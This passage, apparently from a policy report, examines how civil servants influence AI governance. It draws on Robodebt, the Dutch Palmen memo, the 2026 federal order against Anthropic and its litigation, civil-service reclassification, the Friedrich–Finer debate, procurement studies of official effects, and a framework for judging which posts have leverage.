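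The lawyers of 2014 did their job well but had almost no effect, because other people controlled the next document. Policy staff were better placed, since they could have attached two pages of advice to the Cabinet proposal without any special authority, though it might have taken some courage. Officials used to invited authority, who look to their superiors for direction, will find this hard when those superiors have already made up their minds.

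The Royal Commission recommended that legal advice, even in draft, accompany such proposals when they go to ministers or other agencies. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, fully or in principle. The recommendation on legal advice would make it harder for any official to omit a warning from later drafts.

People above mid-level held most of the power to stop the scheme. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission examined the conduct of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. They were Morrison and five former senior officials, including a department's secretary and its chief counsel (NACC 2026).

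### The Palmen memo

A warning from Sandra Palmen, who coordinated legal quality at the benefits arm of the Dutch tax authority, reached the right managers within a day. In December 2016 her manager had asked her to look into CAF-11, a fraud investigation into about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. The authority had stopped the families' childcare allowances before asking for evidence, which the country's highest administrative court ruled unlawful in March 2017.

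The memo addressed how officials had treated these families, not the risk-scoring software that the authority also used. Palmen concluded that the authority had acted reprehensibly. According to a press summary by Nextens, some parents' objections had gone unanswered for about two years, and officials had given the wrong legal grounds for stopping payments. Palmen advised managers to change course completely, uphold the complaint about the case and compensate the parents through a settlement.

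The memo is dated 13 March 2017, and the benefits arm's management team discussed it at an away day on 14 March. The managers set up a working group on compensation. It met twice that month but did not discuss the memo separately. The managers apparently didn't take the memo to the director-general of the tax authority because they wanted to wait for an investigation by the National Ombudsman. The parents got no compensation. In a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the chair said that the authority had not followed the advice.

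No manager seems to have formally rejected the memo. A working group and another body's investigation each gave managers a respectable reason to put off the decision. In March 2020, government auditors studying similar cases decided that the memo fell outside their criteria. Parliament received part of it on 20 October 2020 and the whole text on 4 December, according to *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021), the letter that presented an independent reconstruction of the affair. The October version left out Palmen's "personal policy views", in line with cabinet practice, so until December MPs could read her account of the problem but not all of her advice.

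The Dutch government later told parliament that acting on the memo could have spared people a great deal of suffering, at least for the roughly 300 families in the case. The wider scandal affected tens of thousands of parents. A prompt settlement might have led the authority to re-examine other cases, but that is less certain.

Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for compensating the victims. In September 2025 the benefits agency warned in an internal memo that parents weren't getting all the relevant documents about their cases. According to de Kruif's *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*, her ministry said the memo had "never reached" her. She had more reason than almost anyone to watch for such a warning, so the failure is better evidence of how the organisation passed on bad news than of her attitude to it.

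An official in Palmen's position could ask for a written decision by a fixed date, and for the name of the person who will make it. Managers could still say no, but they would find it harder to leave the matter undecided.

### The order to stop using Anthropic's products

In the Anthropic dispute, leaders made the decision before officials prepared the justification for it. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes. The first draft of GSA's contract clause contained a similar condition. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

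In a social media post on 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply chain risk and that military contractors could not do any business with it.

Officials had already put Anthropic through ordinary checks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Pentagon security agency had cleared the company for classified work after 18 months of vetting. GSA and the Pentagon had authorised Claude for sensitive unclassified work, and the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. These checks tested whether the product was secure but did not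 settle whether the Pentagon should accept a supplier's limits on how it uses the product, which is a reasonable question for political leaders to decide.

The case for the designation was much thinner. It rested on a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth's announcement, while he was also negotiating with Anthropic. The Pentagon's regulations assigned the risk assessment to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. The law also required a reasoned finding that no less intrusive measure would work, but Judge Rita Lin found no discussion of alternatives in the file.

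Civilian agencies started complying within hours. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for agencies. State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Veterans Affairs suspended access "until further guidance is received", and HHS told employees to work out what depended on Claude and what might replace it.

These differences mattered in court in August, when Lin ruled that eight civilian agencies had unlawfully ended their use of Anthropic's products. She ruled in favour of five others on that claim, including Veterans Affairs and HHS, because the evidence did not show that their decisions were final. Whoever wrote "until further guidance" may have been careful or just unsure what to do. Officials who could not refuse the order could still make their response easier to reverse.

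The government-wide order lasted less than a month before a court blocked it. On 26 March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* barred agencies from applying the president's directive or measures they had adopted in response. In August, Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She left agencies free to choose another supplier by lawful means. According to news reports she cited, OMB was preparing in April for agencies to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

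The Pentagon has had more success with a second designation under a different statute. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, called that law rarely used and contrasted it with ending the relationship through ordinary procurement. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

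On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

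Procurement staff had almost no influence over whether agencies stopped using Claude, because the president had made that decision personally and in public. But the routine records they had compiled earlier still affected the lawsuit. Lin contrasted the sudden finding of a risk with the years in which no agency had documented one, and cited the security clearance as part of her evidence.

### Removing the staff

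Leaders can also change how officials apply a policy by replacing or removing staff. On 1 March 2025, GSA closed 18F, a team of software specialists it had set up in 2014, calling it non-critical. 18F helped agencies build software and write better contracts for it. GSA still has an AI safety team for its own high-impact uses, but other agencies lost a source of independent advice that could have helped contracting officers decide what to ask AI suppliers.

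The wider staff losses are large, but it is hard to tell how much AI expertise was lost. Federal science agencies shed nearly 118,000 employees across all kinds of jobs between September 2024 and February 2026, according to Government Executive. The government has also appealed against a finding that OPM wrongfully fired 25,000 probationary workers in early 2025. Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* reports that government lawyers argue the court had no jurisdiction and OPM acted within its powers. Probationary workers are mostly new to their posts, so the dismissals probably included some of the AI specialists agencies had recruited in the previous two years.

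A change in job protection affects policy staff more directly. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to move close to 8,000 posts into a category that makes dismissal easier, according to *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* (Bogardus, 2026). The category, Schedule Policy/Career, was previously called Schedule F. *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026) reports that agencies had one week to reclassify the posts and that the people in them lost most of their civil service protections. An agency can now dismiss them without the usual procedure or right of appeal.

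The order covers 8,000 posts, far fewer than the roughly 50,000 that OPM had earlier estimated might move, and about 0.4% of a workforce of roughly two million. But the category is meant for posts that influence policy, and an analyst who drafts government-wide AI guidance fits that description much better than most federal employees. The order still appears to be in force.

Courts have been less receptive to the broader claim that the president's constitutional powers allow him to dismiss career staff regardless of civil service laws. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman rejected that claim in a case brought by Maurene Comey, a former federal prosecutor. He wrote that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation’s constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). Wagner (2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*) reported in June that a full federal appeals court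 had also agreed to hear a challenge to such firings.

*Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* (Chuzi, 2026) argues that Furman's ruling and a similar one should help other career workers who received the same kind of letter. George Chuzi is a lawyer for dismissed employees and has an interest in that reading, though it follows fairly naturally from the decision. The rulings may do much less for the 8,000, because they enforce statutory civil service protections, most of which the June order took away from the reclassified posts.

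A rule like this can affect what staff write even if nobody loses a job. An analyst who once would have written "this system is high-impact" may now write "some might consider this system high-impact", and a busy superior will read that as permission to proceed. It is too early to know how common this is, and the final document doesn't show that the wording was softened.

### Whether officials should resist

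In 1940 and 1941 the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer argued over what makes an official responsible. Friedrich's *Public Policy and the Nature of Administrative Responsibility* (1940) makes roughly this argument:

1. Officials shape policy while carrying it out, so nobody can neatly separate making policy from administering it.
2. Many of their decisions require technical knowledge that ministers and legislators lack.
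3. Elected leaders therefore can't give instructions for every case or notice every bad decision.
4. Fellow experts can tell when an official has ignored what the profession knows, and the public can object when an official ignores its wishes.
5. Responsible government therefore depends heavily on officials' professional standards and sense of duty, as well as on political control.

Finer replied in *Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government* (1941):

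1. In a democracy the public has the right to decide what the government does, even if it decides badly.
2. The public needs elected institutions to express its wishes.
3. Those institutions must be able to make officials obey.
4. A sense of duty can't replace that power, because officials who answer only to their own consciences will sooner or later abuse their position or mistake their preferences for the public good.
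5. Elected representatives should therefore direct officials "to the most minute degree that is technically feasible".

Finer's last phrase shows that he accepts part of Friedrich's case, since leaders can't feasibly specify everything. The two disagree about what should guide officials when their instructions don't cover a case. Neither answer looks sufficient after Robodebt. Lawyers belong to an old profession with clear duties, yet Holmes found the departments' legal teams "compromised". Ministerial control didn't stop the scheme either. Cabinet approved it on a proposal that left out the legal problem. Friedrich's fourth premise is even weaker for AI assessors, who have no professional body as established as the lawyers' and fewer agreed standards for their peers to apply.

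Much of the argument about "resistance" also groups together conduct that should be treated differently. Suppose a minister wants a fraud-detection model in use by Monday, but an analyst knows the tests are unfinished.

| Conduct | What the analyst does | What the minister can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Explains the risk and recommends a delay | Go ahead anyway |
| Faithful interpretation | Reads an unclear testing rule in the way that best fits its text and purpose, and records the reasons | Ask for the reasons and, within the law, change the rule |
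| Open refusal | Declines to sign a statement that the tests are complete | Give the work to someone else, discipline the analyst or reconsider |
| Covert obstruction | Invents a technical fault or loses the file | Very little, without knowing the real cause |

Finer and Friedrich could both accept the advice and the faithful interpretation. Open refusal is justified in this example because the statement is false. It is also justified when an instruction is plainly illegal. Finer's own premises support this, because the legislature that passed the law has a better claim to represent the public than one minister. An official who merely thinks a lawful policy is unwise has a much weaker case for refusing. That official can object, ask for other work or resign, but has no obvious right to stop the policy.

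Covert obstruction is the hardest kind of resistance to defend, because nobody can correct a decision they don't know about. It can also block policies people support, though they tend to imagine it being used against policies they dislike. In Boston, for example, housing employees whose offices lost applicants' files were defeating racial integration.

Interpretation can turn into obstruction when an official chooses a strained reading to get the result they want. A useful test is whether the official would be willing to explain the reading to the minister. Likewise, an official who calls a risky system low-impact to please a superior should be willing to explain that to an auditor.

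The best argument for political control is that technical knowledge doesn't settle questions of value. An analyst may know that another month of testing would catch more errors, but deciding whether that is worth the delay is a political judgement, and voters can remove a president over it but not an analyst. If staff can quietly outlast any leader they dislike, elections change less than voters think. *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the White House justified moving the 8,000 posts on grounds of accountability. Trump's original order on the category stated that staff need not support the president politically but must carry out his policies faithfully, which on its face is no more than Finer asked for.

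But professional independence gives leaders information that frightened staff would withhold. In the earlier model of delegation, the leader lost 4 by trusting a stricter official and 9 by imposing a fixed rule. The threat of dismissal cuts the loss from 4 to zero if it makes the official adopt the leader's views and still judge each system honestly, but raises it to 9 if it makes the official apply the leader's known preference to every system without examining it.

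The Robodebt and Palmen cases suggest that candour is easier to lose than obedience. In both, the main problem for leaders was that accurate warnings had no effect, rather than that staff disobeyed. The cases support protecting people who give unwelcome advice, but they come from scandals and would look this way even if covert obstruction were common elsewhere.

Ordinary job protection also shelters officials who obstruct policy and take care not to leave proof. But if a government can dismiss officials without a reviewable reason, it can dismiss an analyst for writing an unwelcome memo as easily as for losing a file. A government worried about obstruction could instead quickly reassign officials to other subjects, and keep the requirement to give reasons for dismissing them, with a right of appeal.

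## How much results vary with the official in charge

Replacing an official changes a policy only if the next person would do the job differently. Economists have measured how much results depend on the person, mostly in public purchasing, where governments keep records of millions of similar purchases and a lower price for the same item is clearly better. None of the main studies is about AI, but they offer the best available estimates of how much difference one official makes when all officials work under the same rules.

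### Separating the official from the organisation

If a hospital pays too much for laptops, the official buying them may be careless, or the hospital may be a difficult customer that pays late and demands odd delivery times. Economists can separate these explanations when some officials buy for more than one organisation.

Take two officials, Anna and Boris, who buy the same laptop for a school and a hospital.

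| | School | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | $500 | $600 (predicted) |
| Boris | $550 | $660 |

If we had only Anna's purchase for the school and Boris's for the hospital, we would see a 32% gap in price and could not tell how much came from the official and how much from the customer. Boris's purchase for the school lets us separate the two. He pays 10% more than Anna when both buy for the school, and 20% more when he buys for the hospital than for the school, which together account for the whole gap (1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32). We would then predict that Anna would pay $600 when buying for the hospital. If she actually paid $520, the two effects would not simply combine, and something about Boris and the hospital together would be raising the price.

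With thousands of officials, economists estimate all the effects at once:

*log price = item + official + organisation + unexplained remainder*

Logarithms turn the percentages into numbers that add up. The estimates depend on three assumptions:

- Movers link the organisations. If Boris had never bought for the school, nobody could compare him with Anna.
- Moves don't coincide with other changes. If the school's management was already falling apart when Boris arrived, he would get the blame for it.
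- Officials don't move to places that suit them unusually well. If the hospital hired Boris because he knows medical equipment, the method would confuse that fit with his general ability. It does no harm if good officials tend to join good organisations.

### Sixteen million Russian purchases

*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) applied this method to 16 million purchases of standard goods that Russian public bodies made by electronic auction between 2011 and 2016. Russia suits the method because schools, hospitals and ministries each buy for themselves under the same federal law, and procurement officials often change jobs or serve several organisations at once. The average official in the data worked with 5.2 organisations.

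Best and colleagues used the text of the contracts to sort purchases into narrow product groups, so that they could compare prices for similar items. They then looked at 65,000 cases where an organisation changed its official. Replacing an official from the worst quarter with one from the best quarter cut prices by 18% on average. Prices changed when the new official took over, not before, and the reverse change raised prices by a similar amount. These results are good evidence for the assumptions about timing and fit.

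Best and colleagues' headline result is that officials and organisations together account for 39% of the variation in prices, about half each. This is a ratio of standard deviations, which measure how far prices typically lie from the average. A share of variation more often means a share of the variance, the square of the standard deviation, because the variances of independent causes add up. Squaring the figures in the paper gives a much smaller share.

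| Source of variation | Standard deviation (log price) | Share of the standard deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 0.263 | 21% | 4% |
| Organisations | 0.338 | 26% | 7% |
| Better officials working with better organisations | – | – | 3% |
| Both together | 0.489 | 38% | 15% |
| All prices for the same product and month | 1.280 | 100% | 100% |

The columns don't add up exactly because the figures are rounded and standard deviations aren't additive. The estimates are also minimums in one respect, because the method leaves out differences between groups of organisations that no mover connects.

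A small share of the variance can still be worth a lot of money. If the worst quarter of officials and organisations bought as well as those at the 75th percentile, Russia would save about 12% of its procurement spending, or $10 billion a year. (The figure in the detailed results is 13.9%.) Improving only the officials would save 4.6%, so about two-thirds of the possible saving depends on the organisations.

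The estimated size of the effect depends on how researchers account for luck. An official who has made only a few purchases can look very good or very bad by chance, so Best and colleagues moved each estimate towards the average, with a larger correction where there was less data. This cut the standard deviation for officials from 0.788 to 0.263. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2019) reports that a 2017 version of the study had put the combined share at 60%. For medicines, which can be matched in almost barcode-level detail, the preferred method gives about 20%. Best and colleagues think it is less reliable there because the sample is much smaller, and their other methods give 30% to 40%. The effect is real, but I would not rely much on the exact figure of 39%.

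Officials who paid less also tended to have fewer delays, renegotiations and other problems with their contracts, so their low prices did not come from cutting corners. They attracted more bidders, completed the paperwork correctly and avoided a rush at the end of the financial year. One official buying winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov disqualified a supplier because its application didn't give the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid nearly the maximum price. Regional measures of corruption, by contrast, predicted very little.

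The most useful result for AI policy may be that the effect of a rule change depended on which officials applied it. For part of each year, Russia favoured domestic manufacturers of certain goods. If Russian and foreign goods competed and the foreign ones won, the supplier received only 85% of its bid. On average this barely affected prices, but it saved 12% when the least effective quarter of officials applied it and only 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. Some of the best officials paid more under the policy.

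This is probably because weak officials had attracted few bidders to their auctions, and the preference encouraged local firms to enter. Good officials already had plenty of competition, so the preference mainly put off foreign firms. An evaluation that reported only the average would have shown no effect on prices.

OPM's template for classifying hiring tools could likewise help careless officials more than careful ones, but nobody seems to have tested this.

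### Competence, morale and room to act

Decarolis and colleagues studied US federal contracts for services and construction work, which resemble AI purchases more than laptop or boot purchases do because officials have to specify the work and then manage the supplier. They measured the competence of 96 bureaus by how staff rated the quality of their own unit's work in a government survey, and compared those ratings with contract records from 2010 to 2015.

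Simply comparing agencies would have been misleading because competent agencies often take on harder projects. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest competence ratings, but their contracts had worse delays and overruns than those of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Justice, which had the lowest. Decarolis and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and other office staff, which are unrelated to the difficulty of a bureau's contracts. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in competence reduces days of delay by 23%, cost overruns by 29% and renegotiations by about half.

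These effects are large, but they are for bureaus rather than individuals. Cooperation within the office seemed to matter most, which suggests that one excellent contracting officer may not make up for a badly organised team. The method also assumes that a death affects contracts only by making the bureau less competent. If the person who died was running a project, it might be late for that reason alone.

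Officials' performance can also change with their political leaders. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2021) compared the same procurement officers under presidents of different parties, so differences in ability between officers can't explain the result. When an officer's politics did not match the president's, cost overruns were 8% higher than the average overrun. If a $1 million contract would normally run over by $100,000, a mismatched officer would add about $8,000.

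Spenkuch and colleagues attribute the difference to morale. Officers who disagree with their leaders seem to put in less effort rather than try to obstruct them. In the published version of the paper, which uses personnel records from 1997 to 2019, Spenkuch and colleagues found that political appointees changed with the president but career civil servants did not. A new administration's AI rules will therefore depend partly on people who would have preferred different ones, though the measured effect is modest.

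*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, that tested whether officials do better with more freedom. The researchers worked with the provincial government and 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. Giving officers some of their monitors' authority cut prices by 9% without reducing quality. The gain was larger where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect except where the monitor did not cause delays.

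This is a reason for caution about adding another approval to an AI review, because a slow reviewer can do more harm than the mistakes the review prevents. But the monitors in Punjab were protecting public money, and a lower price at the same quality showed that their checks weren't worth the cost. Someone reviewing an AI system is often protecting people outside the agency, and an agency that skipped the review might look efficient for years before anyone noticed the harm. Even in Punjab, the long-run result could be less favourable because greater autonomy might attract dishonest officers, according to VoxDev's *Autonomy*.

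Evidence from Nigeria points the same way but is weaker. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) combines engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects with a survey of how organisations managed their staff. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those with closer monitoring and stronger incentives completed fewer. In the working-paper version, which covers 63 organisations, completion was 18% higher for each standard deviation of autonomy. Autonomy was not assigned at random, so well-run organisations may both trust their staff more and finish more projects. Most of the projects were construction work, such as roads and buildings, where an engineer can see whether the job is done.

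### When there are too few reviewers

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of OMB, does work closer to AI guidance. Its career analysts read agencies' draft regulations and decide what to question. According to Williams (2016), the office had 77 staff in 1981 and 38 in 2013, while employment at the regulatory agencies nearly doubled between 1980 and 2016.

*Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) examined the office's reviews of more than 22,000 regulations. Politics affected how long reviews took, but they also took longer when the office was understaffed and overworked. This lack of capacity limited the president's ability to speed up priority rules.

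*Empirical Tests for Midnight Regulations and Their Effect on OIRA Review Time*, a Mercatus Center working paper, seems to contradict this. Agencies submit about 7% more major rules in the last months of a presidency, and average review times fall during that period. Both findings could be right. A permanent staff shortage creates a queue, but when a president is about to leave office, reviewers have to finish by a fixed date and may read less closely. Review time alone can't show which rules were read properly.

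The question matters more now that the White House has shortened the reviews. Reviews usually have a limit of 90 days and take 60 on average, according to The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025). Under OMB's new instructions, deregulatory actions get 28 days and some repeals no more than 14, according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda*. Unless the office gains staff or receives fewer rules, its analysts will have to choose what not to read.

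Chief AI officers' staff also have limited time. One analyst who spent two days checking each of Homeland Security's 238 AI uses would need about two working years, while four analysts would need six months. The inventory is due every year. The number of staff could therefore matter more than which analyst does the work, though an agency with more staff may also have leaders who care more about the result. Bednar (2025) found that policymaking capacity varies more between US agencies than people often assume, so results from one office may be a poor guide to another.

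### Why the numbers don't carry over to AI policy

The 39% figure from Russia is not even a rough estimate of how much of AI policy officials and their agencies determine.

Officials' work on AI safeguards can't be compared by a measure like price. An official who pays $500 for a laptop has done better than one who pays $550 for it. If one official labels 10% of systems high-impact and another labels 20%, the difference shows that the person matters, but it doesn't show which of them did better. For that, somebody has to establish which labels were right.

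The share of variation explained by differences between officials can also understate or overstate their control over outcomes. For example, ten analysts might each classify the same 100 systems under a rule that, read carefully, makes 40 of them high-impact. If all ten exempt anything a human signs, and so label only 10 systems high-impact, a variance decomposition would show no effect from who does the work, even though their shared shortcut removed the safeguards from 30 systems. Conversely, if a detailed rule settles 98 of the 100 cases, differences between analysts might explain all the remaining disagreement but affect only two systems.

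The method is even less useful for studying the people who write the rules, because it needs many officials doing similar work many times. Hundreds of officials have applied M-25-21, but only one group drafted it, and nobody can observe what another group would have written under the same director in the same month. A drafter's influence could be much larger than a buyer's, because each sentence reaches every agency, or much smaller, because lawyers and superiors read the text first, and price data can't be used to determine which is true.

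Classification is a better match because officials do it repeatedly, under a common definition, and often without close supervision. The principal-basis test leaves more room for judgement than an order for boots, so the differences between officials could be larger than in Russia. But US agencies have lawyers, checklists and OPM's memo, which all push officials towards the same answer. Comparing agencies' labels can't show how much officials differ, because an agency with a strong AI team may also take on the hardest cases, as NASA seems to with its contracts.

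The finding about Russia's bid preferences carries over best to AI policy, because it depends only on the fact that the same rule can work differently under different officials, and not on the exact size of any official's effect. Agencies that test a new AI form should therefore check how it performs with their weakest and strongest staff, as well as on average.

### A study that would give a comparable answer

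OMB could run a fairly cheap blind test of classification using records it already has. The 2025 inventory has 555 systems that agencies either labelled high-impact or excluded by rebutting the presumption that they were high-impact.

1. Draw 50 of the 555 at random, remove the agencies' names and add a short, accurate account of how staff use each system's output.
2. Recruit 60 officials who do this work, five from each of 12 agencies, and have every official classify all 50 systems alone and give reasons.
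3. Give a template like OPM's to half the officials in each agency, chosen at random.
4. A month later, send everyone ten of the same systems again under different titles.
5. Ask a separate panel of lawyers and technical specialists to agree on the right label where they can.

This would produce 3,000 labels from the main round. Because all the officials classify the same systems, researchers could separate the effects of the system, the agency and the individual without needing officials to change jobs. The repeated cases would show how often officials label the same system differently the second time, which limits how much of the remaining disagreement can reflect settled differences between people. The panel's answers would show whether the stricter officials were also more accurate.

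The results would still need to be corrected for chance, as in Russia. If officials label about 80% of the systems high-impact, chance alone could give their individual rates a standard deviation of up to about 6 percentage points. An observed standard deviation of 10 points would then imply that the officials' underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 8 points.

The weakness of this design is that officials classify anonymous systems without the pressures of a real decision, such as a programme manager who wants approval by Friday or a half-finished impact assessment they would like to avoid completing. An agency with a central review team could study real decisions by assigning new systems to its analysts at random and comparing their labels over a year. Managers sensibly tend to give the hardest systems to the most experienced analyst, but random assignment would prevent this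 from skewing the comparison. The agency could exclude the few systems that really need a specialist.

Comparing the terms that different officers get for the same AI product would be harder. Researchers can follow individual procurement officers through US contract records, as Spenkuch and colleagues did, but they would also have to obtain and read the contracts, and few officers have bought many AI systems. The Russian data averaged about 40 purchases for each pairing of official and organisation. With only two or three contracts per officer, most of the apparent differences between officers would be due to chance.

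Whichever design researchers chose, they should publish how often two officials in the same agency give the same system different labels, which is simpler than a share of variance. Giving each system to a colleague instead would change about 28 of the 555 labels if officials disagreed 5% of the time, and about 165 if they disagreed 30% of the time.

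## Judging which positions have leverage

Nobody has measured whether a drafter at OMB matters more than a privacy officer in a city government. People still have to choose between such jobs, and agencies have to decide where to put their few AI specialists. They can make a better guess by asking what a job controls, at what stage, and what would happen if someone else held it.

### Six questions about a post

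1. How many systems do its decisions reach? Count only the systems that would change if the official chose differently. An analyst who reviews 200 inventory entries may be able to alter only the 15 doubtful ones.
2. Does the official decide or advise? An adviser's influence depends on how often the decider follows the advice, so it helps to ask how the last few disagreements ended.
3. Does the official act before options close? Before a contract, a reviewer can ask for a different product. After launch, the same reviewer may only be able to add a warning to the manual.
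4. How long do the choices last if nobody interferes? An order under a contract may run for two years, while successors may copy a definition for ten.
5. How easily can someone reverse them? This depends on who has the authority, how much work it would take and whether they would notice the choice at all.
6. What would a likely replacement do? That person may be just as competent. If the post would otherwise stay empty, the comparison is with nobody doing the work.

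The answers about reversal and replacement often conflict. OMB's 2024 memorandum on AI use lasted about a year before the Trump administration replaced it. Langevin's comparison of the two texts shows that the new one kept the principal-basis wording, impact assessments, testing before deployment and some form of independent review. It dropped opt-outs and a specific duty to notify the public in plain language. The people who drafted the surviving parts still affect agencies. But those parts may have survived because almost any competent drafter would have included them, in which case the people who wrote them had little leverage. Drafters have the most leverage when they make a choice that a replacement would have missed and that successors have no reason to undo.

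A lasting choice can also end up serving people its author would have opposed. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, uses a formal model to study the procedures that make AI decisions reviewable and legally defensible. These procedures make departures from the law easier to detect, but they can also give later leaders a stable boundary for approval that they learn to work around while appearing to act lawfully.

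### Ten posts compared

The ratings below are judgements about a typical post, and a particular job may differ a good deal. The least familiar of the ten posts is the security authorising official, who decides whether a system is secure enough to go live.

| Post | Likely leverage | Main reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter in a central budget or digital office | High on details, low on prominent questions | One definition reaches every agency, but leaders, lawyers and successors can change it | Strong on reach, as NASA's 407 extra entries show; weak on any individual's part |
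| Acquisition policy specialist | High on technical terms | A standard clause enters many contracts before suppliers sign | Moderate: GSA's drafts changed greatly, but commenters and superiors may explain much of that |
| Contracting officer | Medium | Can negotiate terms or leave them out, within rules that others wrote | Strong on the prices of other goods; none on AI terms |
| Analyst for a chief AI officer | Medium, or high if the chief has another main job | Prepares many classifications that a busy superior may not check | Moderate: labels vary within one department, but no record shows who chose them |
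| Privacy officer | High if every purchase passes through the office, otherwise low | Can act before the purchase, but only on systems that reach review | Moderate: written procedures and interviews from a few cities |
| Agency lawyer | High when leaders must have legal approval, low when they can proceed without it | Other people control the papers that follow the advice | Detailed, but mostly from scandals |
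| Security authorising official | High for delay, low for fairness | A system needs the official's approval, but the review is about security | Moderate, mostly from technologists' accounts |
| Programme manager | High for one system | Often chooses the product, describes its purpose and accepts its risk | Weak: mostly inferred from OMB's rules |
| Technical staff at a standards body | Possibly high, but slow and hard to trace | Other organisations reuse their terms and methods | Moderate on reuse; weak on effects |
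| Frontline supervisor | High for one office | Sets the workload, and so the time staff have to check an AI system's output | Strong on frontline discretion in general; weak on AI |

A position's leverage depends largely on how the organisation arranges the work. Under the City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024), the digital privacy officer has unusually strong leverage. The officer judges how risky a proposed system is, which determines whether it needs a full review, and can approve or reject it at the end. Rating the risk leaves plenty of room for judgement. For example, a chatbot that tells residents how to apply for welfare could be medium-risk or high-risk, and the city's rule of thumb is to choose the higher level when in doubt.

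But the privacy officer depends on purchasing staff to notice that a product contains AI. Their checklist has three questions, including whether the supplier's marketing uses words such as "personalized" or "adaptive". If a purchasing officer misses the signs, the privacy officer may never get to review the system. The handbook describes how the city meant reviews to work, which may differ from what its departments do.

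San José's procedure is also some evidence of what standards staff can achieve. The city aligned its approach with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But the framework doesn't specify exactly how to evaluate risk, so the city built its own test, based partly on a separate research group's risk matrix. The test considers how severe the possible harm is and whether people can opt out. NIST's staff influenced the general approach, while city staff made the choices that determine which systems get a full review. The GovAI Coalition has also given the city's privacy staff much wider reach than their posts alone would give them.

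Programme managers may have more influence over policy than their job title suggests. Carvao, in *When federal agencies pick AI vendors they are buying different policy*, argues that an agency that changes its AI supplier may also change what its system picks up, plays down or misses. If so, a manager who chooses between two tools for summarising public comments also influences which comments officials take seriously. A lawyer or privacy officer reviewing the purchase probably wouldn't notice that influence.

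### A clause drafter and an assessor

Suppose a drafter in a central purchasing office adds a right to test AI systems to a standard clause. Meanwhile, an assessor in one agency examines a few systems closely and recommends changes. To compare them, give each system a score from 0 to 100 for how well it protects the people it affects. The six questions then become a rough formula:

*leverage = systems × improvement × years × chance of acceptance × (1 − chance of reversal) × (1 − chance that a replacement would do the same)*

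Timing affects the improvement, since an official who acts late can change less. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Clause drafter | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Systems reached | 1,000 | 5 |
| Average improvement per system, in points | 1 | 40 |
| Years the improvement lasts | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that superiors accept the proposal | 60% | 50% |
| Chance that someone reverses it before it has any effect | 25% | 10% |
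| Chance that a replacement would do the same | 60% | 30% |
| **Leverage, in points × years** | **360** | **189** |

The drafter has almost twice the assessor's leverage, although the assessor improves each system forty times as much. That lead depends heavily on the two least certain numbers. The next table shows how the drafter's leverage changes as those two numbers vary, with everything else held constant.

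| Chance of reversal | Replacement 30% likely to do the same | 60% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 630 | 360 | 90 |
| 50% | 420 | 240 | 60 |
| 75% | 210 | 120 | 30 |

In four of the nine cases, the drafter scores below the assessor's 189. If the other original numbers stay the same, the assessor moves ahead when either the chance of reversal rises above about 61% or the chance that a replacement would do the same rises above 79%. A change that dozens of suppliers have already demanded probably belongs in the right-hand column, where the drafter always scores lower than the assessor.

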